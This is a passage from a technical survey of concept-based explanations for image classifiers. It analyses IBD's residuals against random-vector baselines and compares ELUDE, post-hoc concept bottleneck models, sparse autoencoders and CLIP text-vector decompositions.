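Zhou and colleagues present the residual as a measure of one limitation of IBD, that it can only identify concepts in its vocabulary. A missing concept does enlarge the residual, but the residual can also be large when the vocabulary has every concept IBD needs.

One reason is the restriction to positive coefficients. In the earlier bedroom example, with class weights of $(2, -1.5)$, this restriction left the whole effect of sky in the residual, even though "sky" was in the vocabulary. The residual, $(0, -1.5)$, has 60% of the length of $w$ and 36% of its squared length. In a bedroom picture with no sky, where the second feature is zero, the same residual contributes nothing to the score. For any fixed set of concepts, allowing both signs can shorten the residual but never lengthen it. Ramaswamy and colleagues give this as an advantage of ELUDE.

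A tighter limit on the number of concepts can also lengthen the residual, even when the vocabulary stays the same. If the garden's sum may contain only "flower", the relative length of the residual rises from 26.7% to 41.7%.

For ResNet18, these two restrictions probably account for nearly all of the residual. An unrestricted fit with all 660 concept vectors would leave almost no residual in its 512 dimensions, provided that about 512 of the vectors are linearly independent, as one would expect of vectors learned from noisy data. A large residual on ResNet18 therefore can't show that the vocabulary lacks concepts.

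ResNet50's feature vectors, by contrast, have 2,048 entries, so weighted sums of 660 concept vectors leave at least 1,388 dimensions uncovered, even if the weights can take either sign and the explanation can list every concept. Missing concepts could well contribute to the 65.9%, but that figure combines their effect with the effect of restricting the weights' signs and the number of concepts.

Fitting each class three times would separate the causes of the residual. The first fit would use the whole vocabulary and allow coefficients of either sign, the second would allow only positive coefficients, and the third would also limit the number of concepts. The residual of the first fit is the part of the class vector that no weighted sum of these concept vectors can reproduce, and each later increase is due to the restriction added in that fit. For the bedroom, the residual's share of the squared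 length would be 0%, 36% and 36%, so the ban on negative coefficients would account for all of it. Zhou and colleagues report only the third kind of fit.

### What random vectors would explain

Even the first of those fits needs a baseline, because meaningless vectors can also explain part of $w$. In three dimensions, a plane captures on average two thirds of a random vector's squared length, since each of the three axes accounts for one third. The vectors for "hedge" and "flower" span a plane, so they would capture about 67% of the squared length of a random class vector. They capture 92.9% for the garden class, which is only about 26 percentage points above chance.

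In general, $k$ independent random vectors in $D$ dimensions capture on average a share of

$$\frac{k}{D}$$

of the squared length of $w$, as long as $k$ is at most $D$. For 660 vectors in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions, that is 32%. Requiring positive coefficients roughly halves the share, because a random vector is as likely to point away from $w$ as towards it. For large $D$, the share is then about $k/2D$, and it takes about twice as many random vectors as dimensions to reproduce any $w$ exactly.

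IBD doesn't use all 660 vectors for a class, but it does choose the best of them, and the choice gives luck more room. A single random vector in 2,048 dimensions captures 0.05% of the squared length on average. The best of 660 captures about ten times as much. The last column below assumes that IBD keeps seven concepts, the number that the topiary garden's percentages imply:

| Network | Dimensions | All 660, either sign | All 660, positive only | Best seven of 660, positive only |
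|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 100% | 64% | about 10% |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 86% | 43% | about 6% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 32% | 16% | about 2% |

These are the shares of squared length that random vectors would capture, calculated from geometry and not measured on the networks. They differ between networks, so residuals from different networks aren't directly comparable. With equally meaningless concepts, ResNet18 would appear better explained than ResNet50 only because it has fewer dimensions.

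The 65.9% residual that Zhou and colleagues report is much better than chance for the kind of fit IBD uses, which combines a few vectors with positive coefficients. Seven random vectors chosen as IBD chooses them would leave about 98% of the squared length unexplained. If 65.9% is a share of squared length, IBD's concepts explain 34% of the squared length, compared with 2% by chance. If it is a relative length, they explain 57%. The first column of percentages implies a residual of 68% for random vectors, close to IBD's 65.9%, but that fit uses all 660 vectors and allows coefficients of either sign.

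This comparison favors IBD too much because it assumes that all directions are equally likely. A trained network's features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and the class and concept classifiers trained on those features are likely to share some of that structure. If the class weight vectors and concept vectors all lay within the same 200 of the 2,048 dimensions, the best seven of 660 random vectors within those 200 would capture about a quarter of the squared length, rather than 2%. Random vectors unrelated to the class would then account for much of IBD's lead over chance.

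A stricter test would shuffle the labels on the probe images, train 660 new vectors in the same way, and run the greedy algorithm with them. The difference between the resulting residual and the original one would be the part of the fit that depends on the concepts. TCAV already compares its scores with scores for random concepts, but Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for the residual. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues compare their method's learned features with a random projection and find that the learned features explain more of the network.

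*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) argues that concept methods generally lack this kind of statistical check. Its own test addresses a related question, whether CLIP's image vectors have any special directions at all. The test calculates two statistics that change when the axes rotate, and compares them with the values expected if every rotation were equivalent. For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far from those values. For images of random noise, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81, so the test correctly found no significant structure. A significant result doesn't mean that the special directions match human concepts. But the 65.9% figure lacks a control like the noise images, which would show what the method reports on material that contains no concepts.

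### A larger vocabulary

Zhou and colleagues warn that adding concepts need not bring the residual close to zero, even with a vast vocabulary, because a network may rely on visual features that don't correspond to any natural human concept. They suggest that describing such features may require new methods.

This can be true even though enough independent vectors can reproduce any $w$. If every concept vector stayed strictly within the part of feature space that human concepts occupy, no number of them could represent a feature outside it. But real concept vectors come from limited data and contain errors that point in all directions. With enough vectors, the errors alone can span the whole space.

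The garden shows how this happens. Its residual is $(0, 0, 1)$ because neither "hedge" nor "flower" uses the third feature. Suppose we add a second vector for "hedge", learned from other photographs, which comes out as $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ because hedges in that collection often appeared next to whatever the third feature detects. Now

$$(3, 2, 1) = 0.17\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.67\,(0.8, 0, 0.6),$$

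up to rounding. The residual is gone and every coefficient is positive, but we have learned nothing about the third feature. The explanation now puts its effect down to hedges. The version that left 7.1% of the squared length without a name was more accurate.

So a small residual does not by itself make an explanation good, and there are easier ways to get one. The class activation map, for instance, has no residual. An approach between that and IBD's fixed vocabulary is to find directions that matter to the class and name them afterwards. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* proposes one such method, principal relevant component analysis. It finds the subspace that contributes most to a class's score on average over a set of images, and treats everything outside as a residue. The paper argues for this search because directions learned from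 annotations may have little effect on the network's output. At the last layer, this means that $w \cdot q$ is near zero for those directions. A vocabulary could contain thousands of accurate concept vectors like these and barely reduce the residual.

### Residuals in vision transformers

No one seems to have published residual sizes for the class weight vectors of a ViT in 2025 or 2026, and the 2018 figure still has no direct follow-up for CNNs either. The calculation for a ViT with a linear head would be the same as for a ResNet, but the chance baseline would be different. In ViT-Base, 660 random vectors with positive or negative weights would capture 86% of the squared length, so a residual of 14% would be no better than chance.

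Recent papers more often report how well a set of concepts reconstructs an image's features, which is a different quantity. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* reports it for ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16 by 16 pixel patches) on 500 ImageNet classes. The method rewrote the patch vectors near the end of the network in terms of named concepts, then passed them through the remaining block, the layer normalisation and the head to classify the image. Reconstruction accuracy was 0.98, which suggests that the concepts left out very little, but the score for deleting concepts was only 0.02, and the concept maps didn't concentrate on particular parts of the object. The paper calls this a negative result and concludes that a method for ViTs should use the class token's attention instead of the patch vectors.

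The class token may also explain the high accuracy. By the last block it has gathered information from the patches in every earlier layer, so the network may be able to classify the image almost regardless of what the patch vectors contain. Replacing the patch vectors with random ones would test this. If accuracy stayed near 0.98, the successful reconstruction would be very weak evidence of how much of the decision the concepts cover.

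## Describing what the labelled concepts miss

The size of a residual measures how much of a class the concepts leave out, but doesn't show what is missing. IBD gives every class its own residual with as many dimensions as the feature vector, so a network with 365 classes has 365 unlabelled vectors that no one can interpret. ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition), which Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed in 2022, represents what the concepts miss with a few directions that all classes share. A person can then look at the images that activate each direction and guess what it stands for.

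### Two fits in sequence

ELUDE needs probe images for which people have recorded which concepts are present. Let $c_i$ be the list of labels for image $i$, with 1 for each concept in the picture and 0 for the rest, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the class that the network predicts. The first fit is a linear classifier that predicts the network's answer from the labels alone:

$$\min_{S} \; \sum_i \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_i,\; S c_i) + \lambda \lVert S \rVert_1.$$

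Each row of $S$ holds the coefficients of one class, which may be negative. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the explanation gives a high probability to the class the network predicts. The penalty $\lambda$, as in lasso, sets many coefficients to zero. This fit uses only the network's predictions, not its features or weights.

ELUDE then freezes $S$ and adds a second set of scores, computed from the feature vector $a_i$:

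$$\min_{U, V} \; \sum_i \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_i,\; S c_i + V U a_i).$$

The matrix $U$ has $k$ rows, each a direction in feature space. $U$ compresses the features to $k$ numbers, and $V$ turns those numbers into class scores.

The order of the fits matters because, if ELUDE trained everything at once, it could set $VU$ to the network's own last layer and $S$ to zero. This would imitate the network perfectly without explaining its decisions. Keeping $k$ small prevents the second term from becoming as hard to read as the network.

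To choose $k$, Ramaswamy and colleagues first find the smallest number of directions that can imitate the network without any labels. They subtract the number of concepts that received non-zero coefficients and take a power of two near the result. For a classifier of 16 scene groups, they needed 32 directions and 29 concepts had non-zero coefficients, which suggests three additional directions. They tried four and eight, and chose eight.

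This rule is only a rough guide. It assumes that each labelled concept replaces one direction, and the 32 can't be a true minimum. With 16 classes, $VU$ has 16 rows, so its rank is at most 16. Using more than 16 directions therefore can't improve the best possible fit, though it may make training easier. Eight directions are half of the most that any linear explanation of 16 classes needs, even though a ResNet18 has 512 features.

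### How often the explanation agrees with the network

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ELUDE on a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The labels came from ADE20K, and for the two simpler tasks they used the 112 objects and parts that occur in at least 150 of the training images. They measured prediction agreement, the share of test images on which the explanation gives the same class as the network. For a ceiling, they fitted an unrestricted linear layer to the network's features on the same probe images:

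| Task | Labels alone | Labels and unlabelled directions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% (6 concepts) | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 scene groups | 46.2% (29 concepts) | over 70% with 4, over 75% with 8 | 78.0% |

The explanation of the indoor/outdoor classifier consists of six coefficients, with positive ones counting towards "outdoor": sky 2.14, tree 1.44, building 0.87, ceiling −0.61, wall −1.32 and floor −1.59. Without the intercept, a roof terrace with sky, a floor and a wall scores −0.77, which means indoor. Adding a potted tree raises the score to 0.67, which means outdoor. This is easier to check than an IBD explanation because each concept contributes either its full coefficient or nothing.

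With 16 groups, the average is 46.2%, but results vary widely between groups. The labels reproduce 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven other groups, including mountains and deserts. Homes are common in ADE20K, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, so a probe dataset with more mountains would give a lower average for the same network.

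The ceiling of 78.0% is low for a layer that can use every feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues take it as a sign of how hard a complex 16-way classifier is to explain. Merging scenes into groups is probably part of the reason, because a single linear score per group can't always reproduce a choice among 365 separate scores.

Across all 365 scenes, ELUDE matches the network's prediction on over 65% of images with 32 unlabelled directions and over 70% with 64. An explanation that uses only the labels does well on a few familiar scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets, but it never predicts 46 of the 121 scenes that the network predicts more than 25 times on ADE20K.

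For this classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ELUDE the same 660 concepts as IBD and compared the six most important concepts for six randomly chosen scenes. Three of the six:

| Scene | IBD | ELUDE |
|---|---|---|
| jail cell | cage, toilet, grille door, vent, ticket window, water tank | grille door, bar, painting, sink, bed, sky |
| auditorium | stage, seat, silver screen, barrels, stalls, grandstand | seat, stage, painting, piano, spotlight, cabinet |
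| embassy | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats | building, stairway, box, board, hedge, floor |

ELUDE concludes that its positive concepts tend to agree with IBD's, but only eight of IBD's 36 entries appear by name in ELUDE's list for the same scene. Some of the differences arise because ELUDE includes concepts that count against a class, as "sky" presumably does for a jail cell. ELUDE also favours common concepts, since a rare label can't improve the fit much.

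### Agreement and the residual

These percentages cannot be compared with IBD's mean residual of 65.9%, because agreement depends only on which class has the highest score. If all classes had the same residual, however long, leaving it out would change no decision, and the named concepts would agree with the network on every image. The residuals did change the decision for one of the earlier garden photographs, where the named concepts favoured "garden" but the network chose "park".

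IBD's coefficients apply to directions in the network's feature space, whereas $S$ applies to labels that people assigned. A network might recognise indoor scenes entirely by the yellowish light of lamps. Pictures with lamplight usually also show floors, walls and ceilings, so the six labels could still predict its answers well. The 95.7% is therefore compatible with a network that never detects a floor. ELUDE fits the labels first, so it also attributes to them the effects of whatever usually occurs alongside them, and it uses the unlabelled directions only to explain what remains.

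### Castles and people eating

Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values of each unlabelled direction to interpret it. With one or two directions for the 16 scene groups, they saw no clear concept. With four, one direction had castle-like buildings at its high end, and another had people eating at its low end. With eight, they found shop windows and golf courses. They suggest adding such concepts to the vocabulary, which would reduce the number of unlabelled directions needed.

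Heatmaps indicate that these directions respond less to the labelled objects than the full network does. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the brightest quarter of each Grad-CAM map with the outlines of those objects. The overlap (shared area divided by the total area covered) averaged 8.8% for the full network and 6.5% for the unlabelled part. Maps for the unlabelled part were often brightest near the edges of the picture. This is consistent with the network also using the surroundings, but the difference in overlap is small.

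The individual directions are less meaningful than the space they span. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$V U a = (V M^{-1})(M U)\, a,$$

so replacing the rows of $U$ with other combinations of the same rows leaves every score unchanged. With two directions, one could use their sum and their difference instead. Castles might then appear at the high end of both, mixed with different things. The fit doesn't favour one set over another, so the castle direction could be partly an accident of training.

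The space itself seems more robust. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-scene classifier into classifiers for each scene group and kept 14 of them. Directions learned from the 16-group task helped explain these 14 much better than random directions did.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to a *concept bottleneck model* of birds, a network that first predicts 112 labelled attributes, such as throat colour, and then computes the species from those predictions. An explanation using only the true attribute labels matched just 29.4% of the model's answers, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. This is surprising because the model bases its answers on predictions of those same attributes. Adding eight unlabelled directions to the explanation raised agreement to over 80%, while reaching that level for the ResNet18 took 32.

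This is probably because the model predicts each attribute as a continuous value, not as yes or no, and the exact value carries extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses this effect, in which the representation of a concept contains more than its label. When ELUDE used four unlabelled directions, some of them picked out roadrunners, scissor-tailed flycatchers or rock wrens, birds it never predicted from the labels alone. A direction for roadrunners helps ELUDE imitate the model, but as an explanation it only repeats the class name.

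### Residual predictors in post-hoc bottlenecks

Instead of imitating a network, one can rebuild its last layer so that the class scores come from named concepts, with a separate term for everything else. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with trained encoders. They learned a concept vector for each concept from 50 pairs of images with and without it, took the dot products with the feature vector, and trained a sparse linear classifier on those numbers. Where the concepts were not enough, they froze this classifier and trained a linear *residual predictor* on the full feature vector to add to its scores. For one class, the result is

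$$\sum_i s_i (q_i \cdot a) + r \cdot a + \text{bias} = \Big(\sum_i s_i q_i + r\Big) \cdot a + \text{bias},$$

if the concept vectors have length one. The expression in brackets is a class weight vector with the same form as IBD's. In IBD, however, the network's own $w$ is given and $r$ is whatever the concepts leave over. Here both parts come from new training on the true classes, so the sum describes a new classifier.

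| Dataset | Original model | Concepts only | With residual predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, 20 objects | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB, 200 birds | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The figures are percentage accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUC for the skin lesion dataset, HAM10000. On HAM10000, using eight medical concepts gives almost the same AUC as the original model. On CIFAR-100, using 170 concepts from Broden lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding the residual predictor recovers 16 of them.

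This recovery shows little about the concepts. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original model" is a linear layer trained on the same features, so a linear residual predictor could come close to it even if the concepts were useless. High accuracy without a residual predictor isn't proof of good concepts either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a classifier can still be accurate when its concept vectors are replaced with random ones. If there are at least as many independent vectors as features, their dot products with the feature vector contain all of its information, and the next layer can recover that information regardless of how the vectors are labelled.

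The residual predictor can also offset a concept's listed weight. Suppose "dog" has a coefficient of 2 for some class, and $r$ includes −1.5 units of the same vector. The explanation lists 2, but the classifier behaves as if the coefficient were 0.5. This can't happen in IBD, because least squares makes the residual perpendicular to the selected concepts, but nothing prevents it here. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its listed weight. They found that the residual predictor mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones alone, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

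A better test is to edit the classifier. In one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' ten experiments, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs had none. They set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights. Across the ten experiments, such edits raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual predictor, and from 65.7% to 71.3% with it. They attribute the smaller gain to information about dogs that remains in the residual.

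But in a second study, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were almost equal (9.9 points without the residual predictor and 9.4 with it). That study used a different set of concepts, learned from text, which may have left less for the residual predictor to account for.

### Later residual variants

Later work has studied another kind of change, in which a person corrects a concept the model got wrong in one image. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a linear residual predictor to post-hoc models that had responded poorly to such corrections. Average performance rose slightly, but corrections helped no more than before.

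A residual can also encode the same information as the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) studies how to prevent this, using four designs and four datasets. The risk is greatest when a model learns the concepts and the residual together. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes one such model, which feeds the concept scores and the raw features side by side into one output layer. Nothing in this design forces the layer to use the concepts. ELUDE avoids this problem by fitting the labelled concepts first.

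Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, focus on what happens to the residual after a correction. Suppose the vocabulary of a bird classifier includes "yellow belly" but not "yellow throat", and one residual variable has learned to track the throat. When a person corrects "yellow belly" from no to yes, an ordinary residual stays as it was and may still count against a yellow bird. Marcou and colleagues model the concepts and the residual variables with one joint Gaussian distribution. For a single concept and a single residual variable, a correction of the concept from its predicted value $\mu_c$ to $z$ changes the mean of the residual variable from $\mu_r$ to

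$$\mu_r + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r, c)}{\mathrm{var}(c)}\,(z - \mu_c).$$

If a residual variable's covariance with a concept is half the concept's variance, a correction that raises the concept by 4 raises the residual variable by 2. Corrections don't change a residual variable that is independent of every concept, and one that follows a concept too closely adds no new information. Training also includes an extra loss that penalises wrong class predictions after all the concepts have been corrected.

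Marcou and colleagues tested the model with 20 residual variables on deliberately reduced vocabularies, such as 22 of the 112 bird attributes. They report that it was more accurate than competing models and that corrections still worked. However, the residual variables have no names, so a user can influence them through the concepts without knowing what they represent.

### Finding directions first and naming them later

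IBD starts with a named concept and finds a direction for it. One can also start by finding directions that cover the features as fully as possible, then look for names for them. Coverage then doesn't depend on a list of concepts, but the names are less certain because each is a guess about a direction that was learned without labels.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* finds concept vectors by factorising a network's features, then trains a new classifier on them that is nearly as accurate as the original network. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original ResNet-50, and used on average only 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image. On Places365, it reached 50.9%, compared with 53.7%.

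The paper also makes a misleading comparison on CUB, between its own 74.6% and 58.8% for a post-hoc model with labelled concepts. The 58.8% matches the result of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose original network scored 61.2%, while the original network in the newer paper scored 76.7%. Each method scored a little over two points below its original network.

The concepts in that classifier have numbers instead of names. Someone inspected concept 1985, decided that it stood for a saw blade, and removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, which reduced the picture's match with the concept. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), language models that can process images name each extracted concept by summarising what it seems to show.

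Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, look for a set of directions at right angles to each other. They reason that a patch of a picture usually shows only one thing, such as a car, a plane or the sky, so with good concept vectors only a few detectors should respond at any one position. Their method rotates the axes of the feature space, favouring rotations in which few detectors respond at each position, those that do respond are confident, and every detector responds somewhere. Without the last condition, the directions scored well below single units on one of the two measures of interpretability.

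They named the directions by matching them with labelled regions, as Network Dissection does for single units. They then summarised the quality of all the matches with two measures, which are areas under curves but reduce to simple sums. $S^1$ adds up the match scores of all the directions, while $S^2$ adds only the best score for each label. If two directions match "sky" with scores of 0.30 and 0.20 and a third matches "bed" with 0.25, $S^1$ is 0.75 and $S^2$ is 0.55.

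On a ResNet18 and a VGG16, the new directions scored higher than IBD's vectors on $S^1$ but lower on $S^2$. IBD has one vector for each of its 660 concepts, while several of the 512 directions can share a label. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that some concepts occupy more than one direction, which IBD can't represent. This would fit the earlier finding that two probe datasets produce very different vectors for the same concept. But a high $S^1$ partly reflects repeated labels, and on the VGG16 even single units scored higher on it than IBD's vectors.

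A full set of directions at right angles to each other would decompose a class weight vector without a residual, as single units do. Everything in IBD's residual would then appear under some label, including labels that match poorly. Doumanoglou and colleagues evaluate only the directions and do not decompose class weights.

Requiring concept vectors to be at right angles also excludes some natural concepts. A car's wheel is part of the car, so "wheel" and "car" should overlap, and Doumanoglou and colleagues say their method can't handle this case. They found that IBD's own vectors on the ResNet18 were 85.7 degrees apart on average, but the closest pair were only 45.5 degrees apart.

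### Sparse dictionaries

A *sparse autoencoder* drops the requirement of right angles and learns many more directions than there are features. It is a small network that approximates each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b_0 + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, the $z_j$ are their activations for this image (nearly all zero), and $b_0$ is a constant vector. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 directions on CLIP's 512-entry vectors, with at most 32 active at a time. They named each direction with the word or phrase whose CLIP vector was most similar.

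They used the dictionaries to interpret a linear classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Taking the dot product of its weight vector $w$ with both sides of the sum gives

$$w \cdot a \approx w \cdot b_0 + \sum_j z_j (w \cdot d_j).$$

Here $w \cdot d_j$ is the right coefficient for each direction. In IBD, such dot products would count the overlap between concepts twice, but this sum represents the features instead of the class weights, so the activations $z_j$ already account for the overlap. The dictionary's reconstruction error takes the place of the residual.

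Kaushik and colleagues list the directions with the largest $w \cdot d_j$. With a standard sparse autoencoder, the names included "beautiful blonde" and "bleach" but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". They attribute the odd names to directions that are active only for images or only for text, which can't be reliably compared with words. They train their own version to activate the same directions for an image and its caption. Its list included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", which suggests that the classifier associates blond hair with women, a known bias of this dataset.

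"Golden retriever" appeared in both lists. Golden retrievers have blond fur, but the "golden retriever" direction may rarely be active in portraits, and would then contribute almost nothing to the classifier's scores. Ranking by $w \cdot d_j$ misses this because a contribution also depends on $z_j$. Multiplying each coefficient by the average activation over the celebrity photographs would give a more useful list.

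They also tested how reliable the names are by classifying images, comparing each image's activations with those of the class names. On ImageNet, this gave 30.3% accuracy with the standard autoencoder and 37.3% with theirs, compared with 68.6% for the original CLIP vectors. For CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, the figures were 65.7%, 84.2% and 91.6%. The autoencoders therefore preserve the match between images and words fairly well for broad categories but poorly for fine distinctions.

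Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, applied a dictionary of the same size to CLIP's patch vectors, with about 12 directions active per patch, and trained a linear classifier on the activations. It reached 78.9% on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, compared with 80.2% and 55.1% for a linear classifier on CLIP's ordinary image vectors. Because the new classifier can also use patch features that the ordinary one lacks, the similar results don't show that the dictionary captured everything in the image vectors. As with the post-hoc models, the weighted sums explain a new classifier rather than an existing one.

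Wittenmayer and colleagues showed crowd workers about 1,000 concepts, each with the images and regions that activated it most. The workers rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. Annotators also described each concept in one or two words, and a language model compared their descriptions with the automatic names. The automatic names were significantly closer to the descriptions than random names were, but random names are a weak baseline, and Wittenmayer and colleagues say that naming still needs work. Specific concepts were the hardest to name. Matching each one to the nearest phrase often failed, so the researchers add the vectors of its more general "parent" concepts before looking for a name.

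As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 directions, classification accuracy rose, while a measure of how consistently each concept picks out the same kind of image region fell.

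## Concept vectors from words: CLIP and vision transformers

CLIP can supply concept vectors as well as names for dictionary directions, so we can get a vector for "hedge" without outlining hedges in photographs.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same dimension. Training on captioned images raises the cosine between each image's vector and its caption's vector, and lowers the cosine between the image's vector and those of other images' captions. The text vector for "a photo of a hedge" therefore tends to have a larger dot product with the vectors of hedge pictures than with those of other pictures, as a concept vector for hedges must. In practice, researchers put the word into several short phrases, such as "a photo of the large hedge", and average the resulting vectors.

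CLIP can use these vectors to classify images. Given a list of class names, it picks the one whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image's vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. If $c$ is the image's vector and $t_k$ is the text vector for class $k$, both of length one, the score for class $k$ is $t_k \cdot c$. The score is linear in $c$, as in an ordinary last layer, and $t_k$ is the class weight vector.

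IBD's vocabulary was limited to 660 objects and parts that annotators had outlined. A text encoder can produce a vector for "red", "coarse" or "in a tree" as easily as for "hedge", and also for abstract words such as "justice". Unlike IBD's concept classifiers, these vectors come without a measure of how well each one detects its concept.

### Regressing class weights on adjectives

In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) applied IBD's equation to text vectors. They trained a logistic regression on CLIP's image vectors to separate malignant from benign lesions, then used ordinary least squares to fit its weight vector $w$ as a weighted sum of the text vectors for 14 adjectives. Every adjective gets a coefficient, which can be negative.

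The adjectives came from ChatGPT, which they had asked for general visual properties and opposite adjectives for each. The list has seven pairs, such as "round" and "pointed", and nothing specific to medicine. They tried the method on breast masses in scanned mammograms and on skin lesions that might be melanoma:

| | Breast masses | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1,226 | 1,467 |
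| AUC of the classifier | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Top words for malignant | asymmetric, large | low contrast, coarse |
| Top words for benign | round, symmetric | smooth, round |
| Cosine between $w$ and the sum of words | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Most of these words match what doctors look for. Round breast masses are often benign, for example, and melanomas tend to have irregular borders. However, "asymmetric" counts towards benign for skin lesions, whereas doctors associate asymmetry with melanoma.

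The cosines in the last row are very low. In a least-squares fit, the cosine equals the length of the weighted sum divided by the length of $w$, so its square is the share of $w$'s squared length that the adjectives account for. That share is 1.2% for breast masses and 1.0% for skin lesions. Fourteen random vectors would account for 2.7% on average in 512 dimensions and 1.8% in 768, the two usual sizes for CLIP models with a ViT encoder. By this measure, the adjectives fit the classifier no better than random vectors would.

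Some of the residual is probably noise, because much of a weight vector with hundreds of entries is accidental when it is learned from fewer than 1,500 images. No vocabulary should explain that part. The AUC of the weighted sum, used as a classifier in place of $w$, would show better than the residual does whether the words are useful.

As a different check, Agarwal and colleagues asked 12 people without medical training to classify 50 skin lesions, then to do it again with the top three words for each class. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because accuracy changed much less between the first and second halves of a session (from 52.7% to 51.7% without the words, and from 60.7% to 63.3% with them). For breast masses, 11 people stayed near chance, at 48.4% without the words and 52.4% with them. The skin result suggests that the words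 carry some information about melanoma, but "smooth" and "coarse" can help a person even if the classifier gives those words little weight. A group that received the same words with the classes swapped would have been a useful comparison.

The method also makes it easy to search for shortcuts. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so Agarwal and colleagues added the word "marker" to the list. Its coefficient was 0.11 towards malignant, similar to those of the leading adjectives. Of the 10% of training images that matched "marker" most distinctively, 45% were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. The best matches showed ink, but also the printed scale of a ruler. The difference in malignancy rates is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the coefficient alone, because it shows that the dataset contains a correlation the classifier could learn.

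CLIP's individual neurons can serve as concepts in place of words. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that many of these neurons respond to one idea in several forms. The neuron they associate with finance, for example, responds to piggy banks and to written dollar signs. A sparse linear classifier on top of the neurons scores each ImageNet class as a weighted sum of a few of them, and the finance neuron is a leading term for "piggy bank". The sum has no residual because the classifier uses only neurons, but each neuron's name is a researcher's summary of what it responds to. A classifier that relies on such neurons can also mistake writing in a picture for the thing it refers to.

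### The gap between images and text

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the *modality gap*. The gap is possible because CLIP is trained only to rank the right caption above the wrong ones, not to put an image and its caption in the same place.

An example with three features shows why it matters. The text vectors are $(1, 0, 1)$ for "hedge" and $(0, 1, 1)$ for "flower", and photographs of the two have the vectors $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. The third entry only distinguishes text from images. The hedge photograph's dot products are 0 with "hedge" and −1 with "flower", so zero-shot classification correctly picks "hedge". But if we write the photograph as a sum of words with nonnegative coefficients, the best fit gives both words a coefficient of zero, because neither text vector has a positive dot product with the photograph.

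Subtracting the average text vector from each word's vector and the average image vector from each photograph's vector solves the problem here. "Hedge" and its photograph both become $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$, so the photograph is exactly one unit of "hedge". SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues' method for expressing CLIP's image vectors as sums of words, centres its vectors this way before fitting. The result depends on which images and words go into the averages.

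The gap affects a class weight vector differently. A classifier trained on these photographs to separate hedges from flowers could have $w = (1, -1, 0)$. The third entry can be 0 because it is the same for every photograph. If coefficients can have either sign, $w$ is exactly "hedge" minus "flower", since the third entries cancel. If they must be positive, the best fit is half a unit of "hedge", which leaves a residual 87% as long as $w$. IBD's restriction to positive coefficients therefore works badly with raw text vectors. Agarwal and colleagues allow both signs and use pairs of opposites, which should help, so the gap probably doesn't fully explain their poor fit.

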